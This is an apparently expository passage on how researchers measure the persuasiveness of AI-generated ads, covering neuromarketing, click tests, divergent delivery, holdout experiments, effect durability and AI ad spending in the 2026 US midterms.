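Marketing researchers have tested whether these methods predict anything that surveys miss. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) showed 37 television commercials to 277 people in four groups. The largest group, of 186, answered survey questions drawn mainly from the ARF's copy-testing research, and 80 of them also took a version of the IAT. The other three groups had about 30 people each. One group wore skin, heart and breathing sensors while an eye tracker followed their gaze, another watched in an fMRI scanner, and the third wore EEG electrodes. The researchers did not test facial coding.

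For 26 of the commercials, they had estimates of advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1 per cent increase in advertising. They then checked how well each set of measures accounted for the differences in elasticity between commercials.

Used alone, the surveys did better than any other method. Of the methods added to the surveys (fMRI, the IAT, eye tracking, EEG and body sensors), only fMRI made a statistically significant improvement. It raised the adjusted share of variation explained from about 54 to 86 per cent, mostly because of activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in wanting rewards. Eye tracking and EEG had some predictive value alone, so they may have picked up much the same information as the surveys, but at greater expense.

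The fMRI result is weaker than it looks. Venkatraman and colleagues fitted an equation with 19 adjustable numbers, including a separate starting level for each company, to only 26 commercials. An equation that flexible can fit past sales closely and still fail to predict new ones, and they did not test theirs on other commercials. Correcting for the five methods they tried also raises the p-value from 0.011 to about 0.055, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. The elasticities came from sales records of national campaigns, not from experiments, so some of them may be wrong.

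Two other studies also link brain activity to commercial success, but neither is a replication. Venkatraman and colleagues describe earlier work by Berns and Moore, who scanned 27 adolescents as they listened to 15-second song clips and found that activity in the ventral striatum was related to sales over three years. Boksem and Smidts (2015), in *Brain Responses to Movie Trailers Predict Individual Preferences for Movies*, linked brain responses to film trailers with the films' commercial success. A replication would use the equation from the 2015 study of commercials, unchanged, to predict sales for a new set of commercials.

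Even a successful replication would only be evidence about products, and brain activity linked to wanting a reward may not predict a vote driven by worry about flooding.

### Eye tracking and AI video

Research on how people look at AI-generated video has so far focused on realism. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips, half real and half made with Google's Veo 3.1. Participants first watched 20 clips and described each in a sentence. They then watched 20 others and identified the AI-generated ones with 66 per cent accuracy.

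Eye movements hardly differed between real and generated clips, but they did differ between the two tasks, describing a clip and looking for signs of AI. When people looked for signs of AI in the generated clips, their eyes rested for less time in each place and jumped further. In one clip, a balloon burst while a stick on the apparatus beside it turned into two. People mostly watched the balloon when describing the clip, but paid more attention to the stick when looking for AI. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may account for part of the change. Still, the result is another reason to leave questions about AI until the end of a persuasion test, since viewers looking for errors may miss the message.

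A second experiment, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), did find differences in how people watched real and generated clips. All participants knew that some clips were AI-generated, and they watched each clip twice. Their eyes returned to the same places more consistently when the clip was generated, perhaps because there was less to explore.

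The researchers then used the gaze of 50 more people to predict whether viewers would rate a generated clip as fairly realistic. The predictions were right for 71 per cent of 300 clips, compared with 60 per cent for a model based on automated measures of video quality and 55 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. With only one viewer's gaze per clip, accuracy fell to 56 per cent, so the method needs gaze data from several viewers.

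Neither experiment measured whether a clip changed anyone's beliefs, attitudes or actions, and the scenes contained no identifiable people and no argument, so the results can't show whether a more realistic clip is more persuasive. Gaze would also be ambiguous evidence of persuasion, because a resident who stares at the waterline in the flood clip may be imagining their own shop under water or may have noticed that the water has no reflections.

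Eye tracking could show whether viewers of that clip look at the caption "simulation". If only 30 viewers in 100 look at it, the caption probably does little to inform the other 70. To find out whether the 30 understood the caption and whether it changed how they would vote, the researcher would still have to ask them.

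## Clicks in live advertising campaigns

Most participants in the tests described so far knew that researchers were studying them. An advertising platform can instead show the flood clip among the ordinary posts in the feeds of people who never signed up for a study, and count how many of them click. Some of the largest comparisons of AI-generated and human-made pictures use these counts.

### From upload to click rate

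Suppose the campaigners want to know whether a generated picture of the flooded high street attracts more clicks than a photograph of a real flood. They upload both to Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, with the same caption and the same link to a page about the vote. They also choose an audience, a budget, a bid, a schedule and an objective. The objective is what Meta tries to maximize, such as the number of people reached or the number of clicks.

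Meta randomly assigns each person in the audience to one of the two pictures, but the assignment only makes the person eligible to see it. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that advertisers compete in an auction every time someone is about to see an ad. An ad's chance of winning depends on its bid and its relevance, which includes a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants. If the generated picture wins an auction for someone assigned to the photograph, Meta withholds it and shows the next best ad. Each display counts as one impression, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions.

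A live advertising test can be cheap. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested AI-written captions on four British audiences, with five versions of an ad for each. Each version had a budget of €20 a day for three days, so the advertising cost at most €1,200 in total. The researchers measured engagement, meaning any interaction with an ad, such as a like, share, comment or save.

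### How many impressions a test needs

Hardly anyone clicks on ads, so a test needs many impressions. For two versions with an average click-through rate of $p$ and a true difference of $\delta$, the number of impressions needed for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, and gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. To tell a rate of 0.65 per cent from one of 0.98 per cent, the campaigners need

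$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.00815 \times 0.99185}{0.0033^2} \approx 12{,}000$$

impressions per version, which would produce about 78 clicks on one picture and 118 on the other. Smaller differences take far more. Telling 3.24 per cent from 3.38 per cent needs about 260,000 impressions per version, even though clicks are more common at those rates.

The formula assumes that impressions are independent, but the same person may see an ad several times. If everyone sees it four times and the correlation between one person's responses is 0.1, the campaigners need 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times as many impressions, or about 15,600 per version. As in a survey experiment, they can learn little about two sources by comparing one picture from each, however many people see the pictures.

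### Different pictures, different people

Suppose the generated picture shows a frightened child and the photograph shows sandbags. Meta's model may predict that parents will click on the image of the child, and so show it mostly to parents. The two pictures then reach different audiences, even though the groups eligible to see them were alike. Researchers call this divergent delivery. A difference in clicks may therefore come from the picture, the audience or both.

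In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that ads with the same target audience reached different proportions of women. They ran 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram in a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit, and 96,150 people saw them. Women made up 52.2 per cent of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, but 47.4 per cent of those who saw ads for patrol officers with a man in the foreground. An unrelated ad against truancy, which showed children in a classroom, reached an audience that was 57.0 per cent female.

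These gaps are modest, and the researchers could see them only because Facebook reports gender. Facebook also records many user traits that the researchers could not see, and differences in those traits can even reverse a result. The table applies the numbers from one of Braun and Schwartz's hypothetical examples to the flood wall.

| Picture | Click rate, riverside residents | Click rate, hillside residents | Riverside share of viewers | Overall click rate |
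|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 3.1% | 1.2% | 42% | 2.0% |
| Photograph | 2.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 2.4% |

Both kinds of resident click on the generated picture at a higher rate than on the photograph. The photograph still has the higher overall rate because the platform showed it mainly to people by the river, who click more on anything about floods. The campaigners would see only the overall rates in the last column.

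Burtch and colleagues measured how common such differences are. Three of the five researchers are regular Meta employees and a fourth works there part-time, so they could use 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user when it ranks ads. In 181,890 ordinary A/B tests, 22 per cent of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. Many of those advertisers had deliberately set different audiences or budgets, but when the settings matched, 14 per cent of differences were still that large in tests aimed at sales or similar actions, and 5 per cent in tests aimed at awareness. In 3,204 tests that compared a campaign with a random group not shown its ads, 0.16 per cent of differences were that large.

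Researchers disagree about whether an experimenter can avoid the problem. Braun and Schwartz argue that nobody can switch relevance off, even during a test. Burtch and colleagues reply that careful settings can make its influence very small. They recommend aiming for reach instead of clicks, giving every version the same budget, bid, schedule and audience, and choosing by hand where the ads appear. They also looked for tests in which each person saw the ad about once. They found no sign of imbalance in the three tests that met their strictest criteria, in 17 similar tests from the previous two years, or in a team member's earlier test with five pictures and 1.8 million impressions.

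That is fairly good evidence that the settings help, but outside researchers can't repeat the check because Meta reports only age and gender. Burtch and colleagues suggest distrusting a test if the t-statistic for any difference in age or gender exceeds 1.5, and warn that passing doesn't guarantee balance on anything else. The settings also make the test less like a real campaign. An advertiser who wants sales will let the platform look for buyers and care about the combined effect of picture and audience, but measuring how persuasive a generator's pictures are requires separating the two.

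### AI pictures against human ones

Four studies have compared clicks on AI-generated and human-made pictures in live campaigns: *The power of generative marketing* (Hartmann, Exner and Domdey, 2025); *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025); *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* (Daviet and Nishimura, 2026); and a study by Hyesoo Lee and three colleagues, whose abstract appears in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

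| Study | What the AI pictures competed with | Clicks on the AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Professional stock photography | Up to 50% more than a human-made image |
| Lee and colleagues | Ads by human experts | Up to 19% more if fully generated; no significant gain if AI only modified a human design |
| Daviet and Nishimura | A professional designer, and an AI that optimised for beauty | 0.98%, against 0.65% and 0.78% |
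| Exner and colleagues | Other ads from the same advertiser | No significant difference on average |

The "up to" figures in the first two rows are for the best AI ads, so the average AI ad must have done worse. Picking the best of several ads also favours lucky ones. Hartmann and colleagues' field study had more than 173,000 impressions. Suppose ten banners, nine of them AI-made, had shared these equally, and every banner had a true click-through rate of 0.5 per cent. Chance alone would put the best AI banner about 16 per cent ahead of the human one on average. Under those assumptions, luck is unlikely to explain a 50 per cent lead, but it could easily inflate one.

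In Lee and colleagues' study, which ran on Google's network of banner ads, the AI could redesign the product's packaging as well as the ad. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* shows some of the shampoo ads, including a few fully generated ones with a newly designed bottle. Ads with AI-designed packaging did best, so the top figure may partly reflect a more attractive product. A company that has to sell its existing bottle could not use such an ad. The AI-modified ads kept more of the human design but changed details such as the background or a face, and people found them less realistic.

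The study found no significant gain for modified ads, but this is weak evidence that they are no better. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by an advertising software company, reports that the study had 105,999 impressions in total. Split evenly among three kinds of ad, that is about 35,000 each, including any labelled versions. Even at a click-through rate of 4 per cent, which is high for a banner, detecting a 10 per cent improvement would take about 40,000 impressions per version.

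Daviet and Nishimura tested a system built to win clicks. It combined an image generator with two neural networks, which together predicted how well a picture would perform and whether it suited the brand. The system chose pictures to test, learned from the results and chose again. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), the client was an outdoor-activities company advertising on Instagram. The system outperformed a human designer by 51 per cent, a lead that reflects both generation and selection. A rival AI that selected for beauty outperformed the designer by only 20 per cent, so the selection criterion seems to matter a good deal.

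Eighteen months later, with no retraining of the model, the AI pictures had a click-through rate of 3.38 per cent, compared with 3.24 per cent for the company's current human-made campaign. The AI pictures' advantage had shrunk from 51 per cent to 4 per cent, though INFORMS presents the result as confirmation that it lasted. The human designs were also new, so it is unclear whether the AI pictures had become less effective or the human designs had improved. Both rates were several times higher than before because this test took place in the booking season, so the time of year affected clicks much more than who made the picture.

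### Matching sibling ads

In *AI in disguise*, Exner and colleagues use records of live ad campaigns rather than a few pictures that researchers picked. The records come from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today, and cover 305,121 ads and 16.4 billion impressions. In July 2023, Taboola gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. Comparing all the AI pictures with all the human-made ones would be misleading, because advertisers chose when to use the tool and may have tried it mostly on products that attracted few clicks, or mostly on products that attracted many.

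The researchers therefore looked for sibling ads, which belonged to the same advertiser and campaign, promoted the same product, led to the same web page and started on the same day, but some had an AI picture and others a human-made one. Slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues include examples for unsold gazebos and a small electric car for seniors, with identical captions under different pictures. Because advertisers keep successful ads running longer, the researchers stopped counting for a whole group of siblings as soon as one of its ads ended. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers, with about 370 million impressions, or 2 per cent of the total.

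When the researchers added up all the clicks on these ads, AI pictures had a click rate of 0.76 per cent and human ones 0.65 per cent, a lead of 17 per cent. When they compared each AI picture only with its siblings, AI pictures had an estimated 7 per cent fewer clicks, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. The lead in the totals presumably arose because AI pictures had a larger share of the impressions in campaigns that were popular anyway. "Comparable" is a generous summary of these results, because the interval makes a large average advantage for AI unlikely but is consistent with a substantial disadvantage.

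Exner and colleagues then had five people rate each picture on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". They estimate that AI pictures rated "likely human-made" get about 17 per cent more clicks than human-made ones with the same rating, while AI pictures rated "definitely AI-generated" get about 21 per cent fewer. The two kinds get equal clicks just past the middle of the scale, and the average AI picture fell slightly on the human side of that point.

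Garish colours may put people off an ad whoever made it, which could explain why pictures that looked AI-made drew fewer clicks. The researchers lean towards the view that people punish ads they suspect of being AI-made, but nobody randomly assigned the pictures' appearance, and raters thought pictures with intense colours looked more like AI. Human-made pictures that looked like AI had the lowest raw click rate, 0.55 per cent, which fits the colour explanation. The researchers adjusted for colour, faces, sharpness and other features, but a rating of "looks like AI" may also capture flaws that those measures miss.

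Stable Diffusion 2 is also old for an image generator. A later, December 2025 version of *AI in Disguise* includes a smaller check with models from 2024 and 2025. According to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, the newer models made more convincing pictures, though people still recognised some as artificial. If newer pictures look human more often, the average result could now favour AI, but the check tested appearance, not clicks.

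### Which studies divergent delivery affects

All four studies are exposed to divergent delivery to some degree. Lee and colleagues used Google's network, and Daviet and Nishimura used Instagram. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues warn in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that both companies' testing tools do not assign ads to consumers truly at random. Netzer and colleagues cite the field study by Hartmann and colleagues as an example of an individual A/B test, so the same doubt applies unless its banners reached people at random.

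In Daviet and Nishimura's study, the problem may affect more than the final comparison. Their system learned from clicks, so it could have favoured pictures that Instagram happened to show to people who click often. That would still help the company sell holidays, but it would make the pictures look more appealing than they are.

Exner and colleagues acknowledge the issue, but point out that Taboola knows less about its users than Meta does, and that the results held up in the first few days of a campaign, when the algorithm has had little time to learn. They also report that AI and human pictures did not differ in daily impressions. This is weak evidence, because the estimate was 27 per cent fewer impressions for AI pictures (p = 0.06). The platform may well have treated the two differently, and equal numbers of impressions wouldn't have shown that the same kinds of people saw both.

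### A label on the ad

Lee and colleagues also found that disclosing the use of AI reduced clicks by up to 31.5 per cent. NYU Stern describes this as the effect of telling consumers that AI was used. According to The Decoder, though, the figure compares labelled AI ads with unlabelled human-made ones, so it combines the effect of the label with that of the picture. If a human-made ad got 100 clicks, the unlabelled AI version 119 and the labelled AI version 68.5, the label would have cut clicks by 42 per cent. If the unlabelled AI version also got 100, the label would have cut them by 31.5 per cent.

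Both figures are much larger than the effect of labels on written policy arguments, which was too small to detect in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The results are compatible because everyone in that experiment received the whole message, whereas someone scrolling past a banner can see the label and dismiss the ad before reaching the argument. A label could therefore reduce a campaign's total effect without making the message less persuasive to those who read it.

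The label's visibility probably matters. In *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, Sharma (2026) announced that Google would disclose AI use in a panel that people open from a menu on the ad. Few people are likely to look there. In the European Union, India and New York, a notice also appears on the ad itself, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*. Lee and colleagues' result is more relevant to those notices than to the panel. Google has also required disclosure of synthetic content in election ads since 2023, so a click test of an unlabelled political clip could overstate how well a compliant campaign would perform.

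### Interest and persuasion

A click shows that someone wanted to see what the ad linked to. An opponent of the flood wall may click to find something to complain about, and a teenager may click out of curiosity about the flooded car in the picture. A resident whom the picture persuades to vote for the wall doesn't need to click.

Because clicks are so rare, an image's effect on people who don't click can easily matter more than its effect on those who do. Suppose everyone who clicks reads the campaign's page and becomes 20 points more favourable to the wall. The generated picture has a click-through rate of 0.98 per cent, so its clickers raise average support among all viewers by 0.0098 × 20, or about 0.2 points. The photograph has a rate of 0.65 per cent, which adds 0.13 points. Now suppose the photograph also raises support by half a point among everyone who sees it, while the generated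 picture affects only people who click. The photograph's total effect is then 0.63 points, about three times that of the generated picture, with a third fewer clicks.

Even in commerce, more clicks need not mean more sales. Exner and colleagues measured how often clicks led to purchases for ads meant to produce them. The odds were 18 per cent higher for ads with AI pictures, but the interval runs from 5 per cent lower to 46 per cent higher. They conclude that AI can raise clicks "without sacrificing conversions", which is plausible but too strong, because the interval includes a small decrease. A more direct test would compare purchases or votes among people shown the ad with those in a random group who never saw it.

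Survey opinions of an ad may not predict how people respond to it on a platform either. El Fraihi and colleagues showed their ads to survey participants from the same groups they had targeted on Meta. Most groups preferred the non-personalised captions, but those captions did no better than the others in the live test. When older adults judged what would appeal to their peers, they favoured the one approach that significantly reduced engagement. Divergent delivery may explain part of the mismatch. The ads varied in wording, not in pictures.

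AI pictures matching or beating human ones on clicks is consistent with human-made video ads scoring higher in the Ipsos–Syracuse pre-test. Ipsos tested 30-second films on memory and brand choice, and the AI films competed with the work of major brands. The click studies tested single pictures, often against stock photographs or images uploaded by ordinary advertisers. A puzzling picture may get clicks without making people remember the brand, while a film that tells its whole story gives viewers little reason to click. Testers could run the same ads in a survey and on a platform set to maximise reach to find out how much of the gap comes from measuring different outcomes.

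## Purchases, votes and lasting change

The flood-wall campaigners want votes and a shop wants sales, both of which happen later than a click and usually where the advertising platform can't record them. To measure how a picture affects votes or sales, researchers need a randomly chosen group that the campaign doesn't target, a record of what everyone in the study did afterwards, and far more people than a click test requires.

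### Holdout groups and ghost ads

Suppose the wall goes to a county-wide vote and the campaigners have a list of voters. They randomly choose half of the list to be eligible for the generated picture and withhold it from the other half, the holdout group. After the vote, they compare turnout in the two halves.

Many eligible people will never see the picture. If 40 per cent see it and it raises their turnout by 1 percentage point, turnout in the two halves differs by only 0.4 points. The number of people a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it must detect, so the campaigners need 6.25 times as many people (1/0.4²) as they would if everyone saw the picture.

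The people who saw the picture should be compared with people in the holdout group who would have seen it, but those people are hard to identify. Comparing the viewers with the whole holdout group can mislead, because people who spend hours on the app are more likely to see the picture, and they may also be younger than the rest and less likely to vote whatever they see there.

One solution is to show the holdout group a placebo, such as a charity's ad, and record who sees it. But the campaigners then have to pay for the placebo too, and a platform that optimises delivery may show it to different people. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) describe a cheaper method in *Ghost Ads*. The platform works out when the campaign's ad would have won an auction for someone in the holdout group, records a "ghost ad" for that person, and shows them the runner-up. Researchers then compare people who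 saw the ad with people who have a ghost ad. In the example, this reduces the multiple from 6.25 to 1/0.4 = 2.5, because the analysis leaves out only people whom the ad could not have reached.

Johnson and colleagues tried the method on an online retailer's ads to people who had already visited its site. The ads raised visits by 17.2 per cent and purchases by 10.5 per cent, so anyone who used visits to estimate the ads' effect on sales would have overestimated it.

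Only the platform can record ghost ads, since nobody else sees the auctions. Ghost ads also don't prevent divergent delivery when a test compares two pictures, because the platform may still choose a different audience for each.

### Randomising by area

A campaign can't show a television ad to one household and reliably keep it from the neighbours. Online clips also spread, and if people in the holdout group receive a clip from friends, the two groups become more alike and the clip's effect looks smaller. Researchers can deal with both problems by randomly choosing whole areas to receive the ad or clip. For a ballot measure, they may then be able to compare actual votes using official results for each polling district, instead of surveying voters.

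Because neighbours resemble each other, a test that assigns whole districts needs more people than one that assigns voters individually. If it covers 20 districts with 1,000 voters each, and the correlation between the behaviour of two voters in the same district is 0.01, it needs 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, times as many people. Its 20,000 voters provide about as much information as 1,800 individually assigned ones. Adding voters to each district would hardly help, so researchers need more districts, just as a survey experiment needs more videos.

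### Matching people to records

When researchers assign individuals to groups, they have to find out whether each person voted or made a purchase. American states keep files showing who voted in each election, and researchers can link these to a campaign's list by name, address and age. Shops can link ad viewers to purchases through an email address or a loyalty card.

It is safest to match people to their records before assigning them to groups, and to include only those with a match, so that the ad can't affect who is counted. Mistaken matches make effects look smaller. If one match in ten is to the wrong person, the measured effect will be about a tenth too small, because the ad has no systematic effect on what those people did.

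Voter files show who voted but not whom they voted for, because the ballot is secret. If a picture persuaded 500 regular voters to switch sides, the files would not show it. Researchers need results by area or a survey to detect those switches, and the people who answer surveys may not be typical.

### Why these tests cost so much

Purchases are much rarer than clicks. Suppose 0.10 per cent of people buy a product without seeing an ad and 0.11 per cent buy it after seeing one, an increase of a tenth that many advertisers would be pleased with. The formula used earlier for clicks gives

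$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.00105 \times 0.99895}{0.0001^2} \approx 1.7 \text{ million}$$

people in each group. For an increase of a twentieth, the figure is about four times as large.

The amount people spend is even harder to measure because it varies so much. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large advertising experiments by American retailers and financial firms. Most reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, if the estimated profit was 25 per cent of the money spent, the true return could be anywhere from a 25 per cent loss to a 75 per cent profit.

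In their illustrative example, a campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the firm keeps half of each extra dollar in sales. To earn a 25 per cent return, the ads have to increase sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales are $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds. Just distinguishing a 35-cent effect from zero takes 16 × 75²/0.35², or about 735,000 people per group.

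Uplift is harder to detect than the effect of an ad, because it is a difference between two effects. If a generated picture were a fifth more effective than the human-made one, it would add another 7 cents per person, and detecting that difference would take about 18 million people per group. Few advertisers could run such a test, so a lack of sales experiments favouring AI pictures is not evidence that the pictures fail to increase sales.

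### Two million voters

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) report one of the largest experiments on digital campaigning in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. It covered 2 million persuadable voters in five closely contested states before the 2020 presidential election. An $8.9 million programme showed the treatment group social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden for eight months. The researchers then checked voter records to see who had voted.

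There was no evidence that the ads changed overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden (standard error 0.2) and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump (standard error 0.3). The 0.7-point difference between the groups was just statistically significant (p = 0.036).

This is good evidence that the programme did not have a large effect on turnout. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because voter files don't record whom people voted for. The experiment also tested the ad programme as a whole, so it can't show which pictures or films caused any effect.

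A test of AI-generated ads on this scale would have the same limits. If a human-made programme raised turnout among supporters by 0.4 points and an AI-made one by 0.5, detecting the 0.1-point difference would take about 4 million supporters in each group, assuming turnout near 50 per cent. Data on who voted in past elections would reduce that number, though probably not enough to make the test affordable.

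### How long the effect lasts

A picture helps the campaign win a vote only if some of its effect lasts until people vote. Researchers can measure this by questioning the same people again days or weeks later, and the picture with the larger effect at first may have the smaller one by then. Suppose one picture raises support for the wall by 2 points and its effect halves every week, while another raises support by 1 point and its effect halves every four weeks. After two weeks, the first has an effect of 0.5 points and the second 0.7, so a campaign that measured only first-day effects would choose the less effective picture for a vote two weeks away.

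Persuasive effects may drop sharply in the first days and then level off, so one follow-up isn't enough to show how they fade. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) tested about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the governor of Texas. They randomized when the television ads began in each media market and how many ran, and interviewers telephoned about 1,000 voters a day. The ads had a strong effect on whom people preferred, but it soon faded. Hackenburg and colleagues still found a small effect five to ten months after text conversations, which suggests that conversation can have a more lasting effect.

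Follow-ups need more people than the first survey because effects shrink over time. With a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment, detecting an effect of 2 points takes about 900 people per group. Detecting the 0.5 points left after two weeks takes 14,400 per group. If only 70 per cent return, researchers must start with more than 20,000 per group. As in the first survey, they should check whether one group loses more people than another.

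The first survey can prolong an effect, because answering questions about the wall right after they watch the clip gives people a reason to think about it. Researchers can test for this by leaving those questions out for a random half of the sample.

Sales records avoid the problem of people not returning, but they must cover a long enough period. An ad may lead people to buy shampoo this week that they would otherwise have bought next month. A one-week test would count those purchases as extra sales, while a two-month test would show that total sales hadn't changed. The longer test also picks up more purchases unrelated to the ad, which makes its estimate less precise.

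### Changing minds and getting signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gives reasons to doubt that changes in attitude reliably predict changes in action. If they did, testers could avoid much of this expense. In the paper's two experiments, 14,779 British adults had text conversations that lasted about seven minutes on average. AI models tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

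The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which compared eight strategies.

| What the AI tried | Rise in petition signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how they would act | 21.2 |
| Drawing out more and more specific promises | 20.6 |
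| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four were appeals to emotion, self-image and the regret a person might feel later, and evidence that individual action makes a difference. Their effects were between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

Giving facts about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but was the least effective at getting signatures. In the first experiment, too, giving facts raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but it increased signing only about as much as the random instructions did (12 points, compared with 13).

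The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies, these estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects are uncorrelated. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The results for facts are more convincing because they compare randomly assigned groups of about 1,000 people or more.

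The changes in attitudes and in signing also seem to have come from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had.

An image test that measures only attitudes could miss a picture's main effect. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 viewers, half support the wall, half oppose it, and 40 per cent of each side would vote. One picture converts 100 opponents. Forty of them vote, and because those votes move from one side to the other, the margin changes by 80. A second picture converts nobody but reminds supporters when to vote, raising their turnout from 40 to 42 per cent and adding 100 votes to the margin. An attitude test would score the second picture at zero, even though it helps the campaign more.

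It is unknown whether real pictures behave like this. The experiments used conversation, and a still image can't draw out a promise or adapt a plan to someone's working hours. The participants were also paid for their attention and could sign immediately, whereas a resident who sees the flood clip has to remember to vote days later. Even so, adding a petition or a donation to an image test takes little effort and would show whether the pictures that change attitudes most also lead to the most action.

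### The 2026 American midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first in the United States with heavy spending on AI-generated advertising. Academics at the Wesleyan Media Project, who track political ads, published one of the most detailed public counts in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By early September they had identified 164 ads that used AI, with just under $80 million behind them, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. By mid-October the count had reached 220 ads and at least $137 million, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a total of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies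 that the 2024 figure was under $63,000.

NPR reported after the election that AI-generated ads did not sway voters, but spending totals and election results can't show whether that is true. If a candidate backed by AI-generated ads lost by 4 points, the candidate might have lost by 5 points or by 3 without them. Isolating the effect of AI would also require knowing how the candidate would have done if the same money had paid for human-made ads.

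Comparing races with and without AI ads doesn't solve the problem, because campaigns did not adopt AI at random. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republicans were relying on AI to defend majorities they might lose, while Democrats, with few exceptions, kept it out of their ads. In the September count, 83 per cent of the spending was pro-Republican and 14 per cent pro-Democratic. The comparison would therefore be mostly between Republican and Democratic campaigns, in a year when voters had many other reasons to prefer one party. Republican strategists were also using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events, so even a difference between two Republican campaigns might not be due to the ads.

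Wesleyan Media Project compiled its list of AI ads from news reports, disclaimers, an ad-tracking company and its own staff, who looked for AI visuals. It calls its total an undercount, and 69 per cent of the ads it found had no disclaimer. Any comparison with human-made ads would wrongly count unrecognised AI ads as human-made. The listed ads may also be unusually crude or provocative, and in the click data from Taboola, pictures that looked AI-made did worse than those that didn't.

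Even a fair comparison of races would miss effects of a plausible size. Suppose 40 races had AI ads, 40 similar races had none, and results in individual races differed from forecasts by a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference between the two groups would be about 1.8 points either way. Professional political ads usually move people by only 1 or 2 points in surveys, where everyone watches the ad, and by far less in the field. AI ads could have been twice as effective as human-made ones without a detectable difference in the results.

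View counts don't measure persuasion. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad in which James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children. The ad had millions of views, though some were presumably repeat views or came from people who couldn't vote in Texas. The count also doesn't show whether the ad lowered anyone's opinion of Talarico, amused people who already disliked him, or led people to support him because it annoyed them.

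Some possible effects wouldn't appear in a comparison of votes. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt real footage. If that doubt harmed candidates of both parties equally, vote shares would stay the same.

Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* similarly rejected both the predictions of disaster in 2024 and the later claims that AI hadn't mattered, because "too little data is available to draw concrete conclusions". There was far more AI advertising to study in 2026, but no campaign or academic group appears to have published a randomised test of whether it changed votes. A campaign could have run one by assigning some areas to an AI-made ad, others to a human-made ad with the same message, and the rest to neither. Some may have done so privately, or at least tested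 their ads in surveys, and the results could take years to appear, as Swayable's did.

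## Content tailored to a culture or a person

In the examples so far, all the residents have seen the same flood clip. With a generator, the campaigners could instead make a version for each neighbourhood, or even each voter, for about a dollar a clip. Testing whether tailored clips beat a single shared one is harder than testing whether a clip persuades people at all, because audiences also differ in how easy they are to persuade.

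### Faces, language and values

Suppose many of the town's voters were born in Poland. The campaigners could change the faces and clothes in the clip, move the flood to a street with Polish shops, or add a familiar church. They could have the narrator speak Polish, or English with a Polish accent. These are surface changes, because the argument stays the same. A deeper change gives people a different reason to vote for the wall. The narrator might say the wall will protect the house you have paid for in one version, and your elderly neighbours in another. Cultural tailoring includes both kinds of change.

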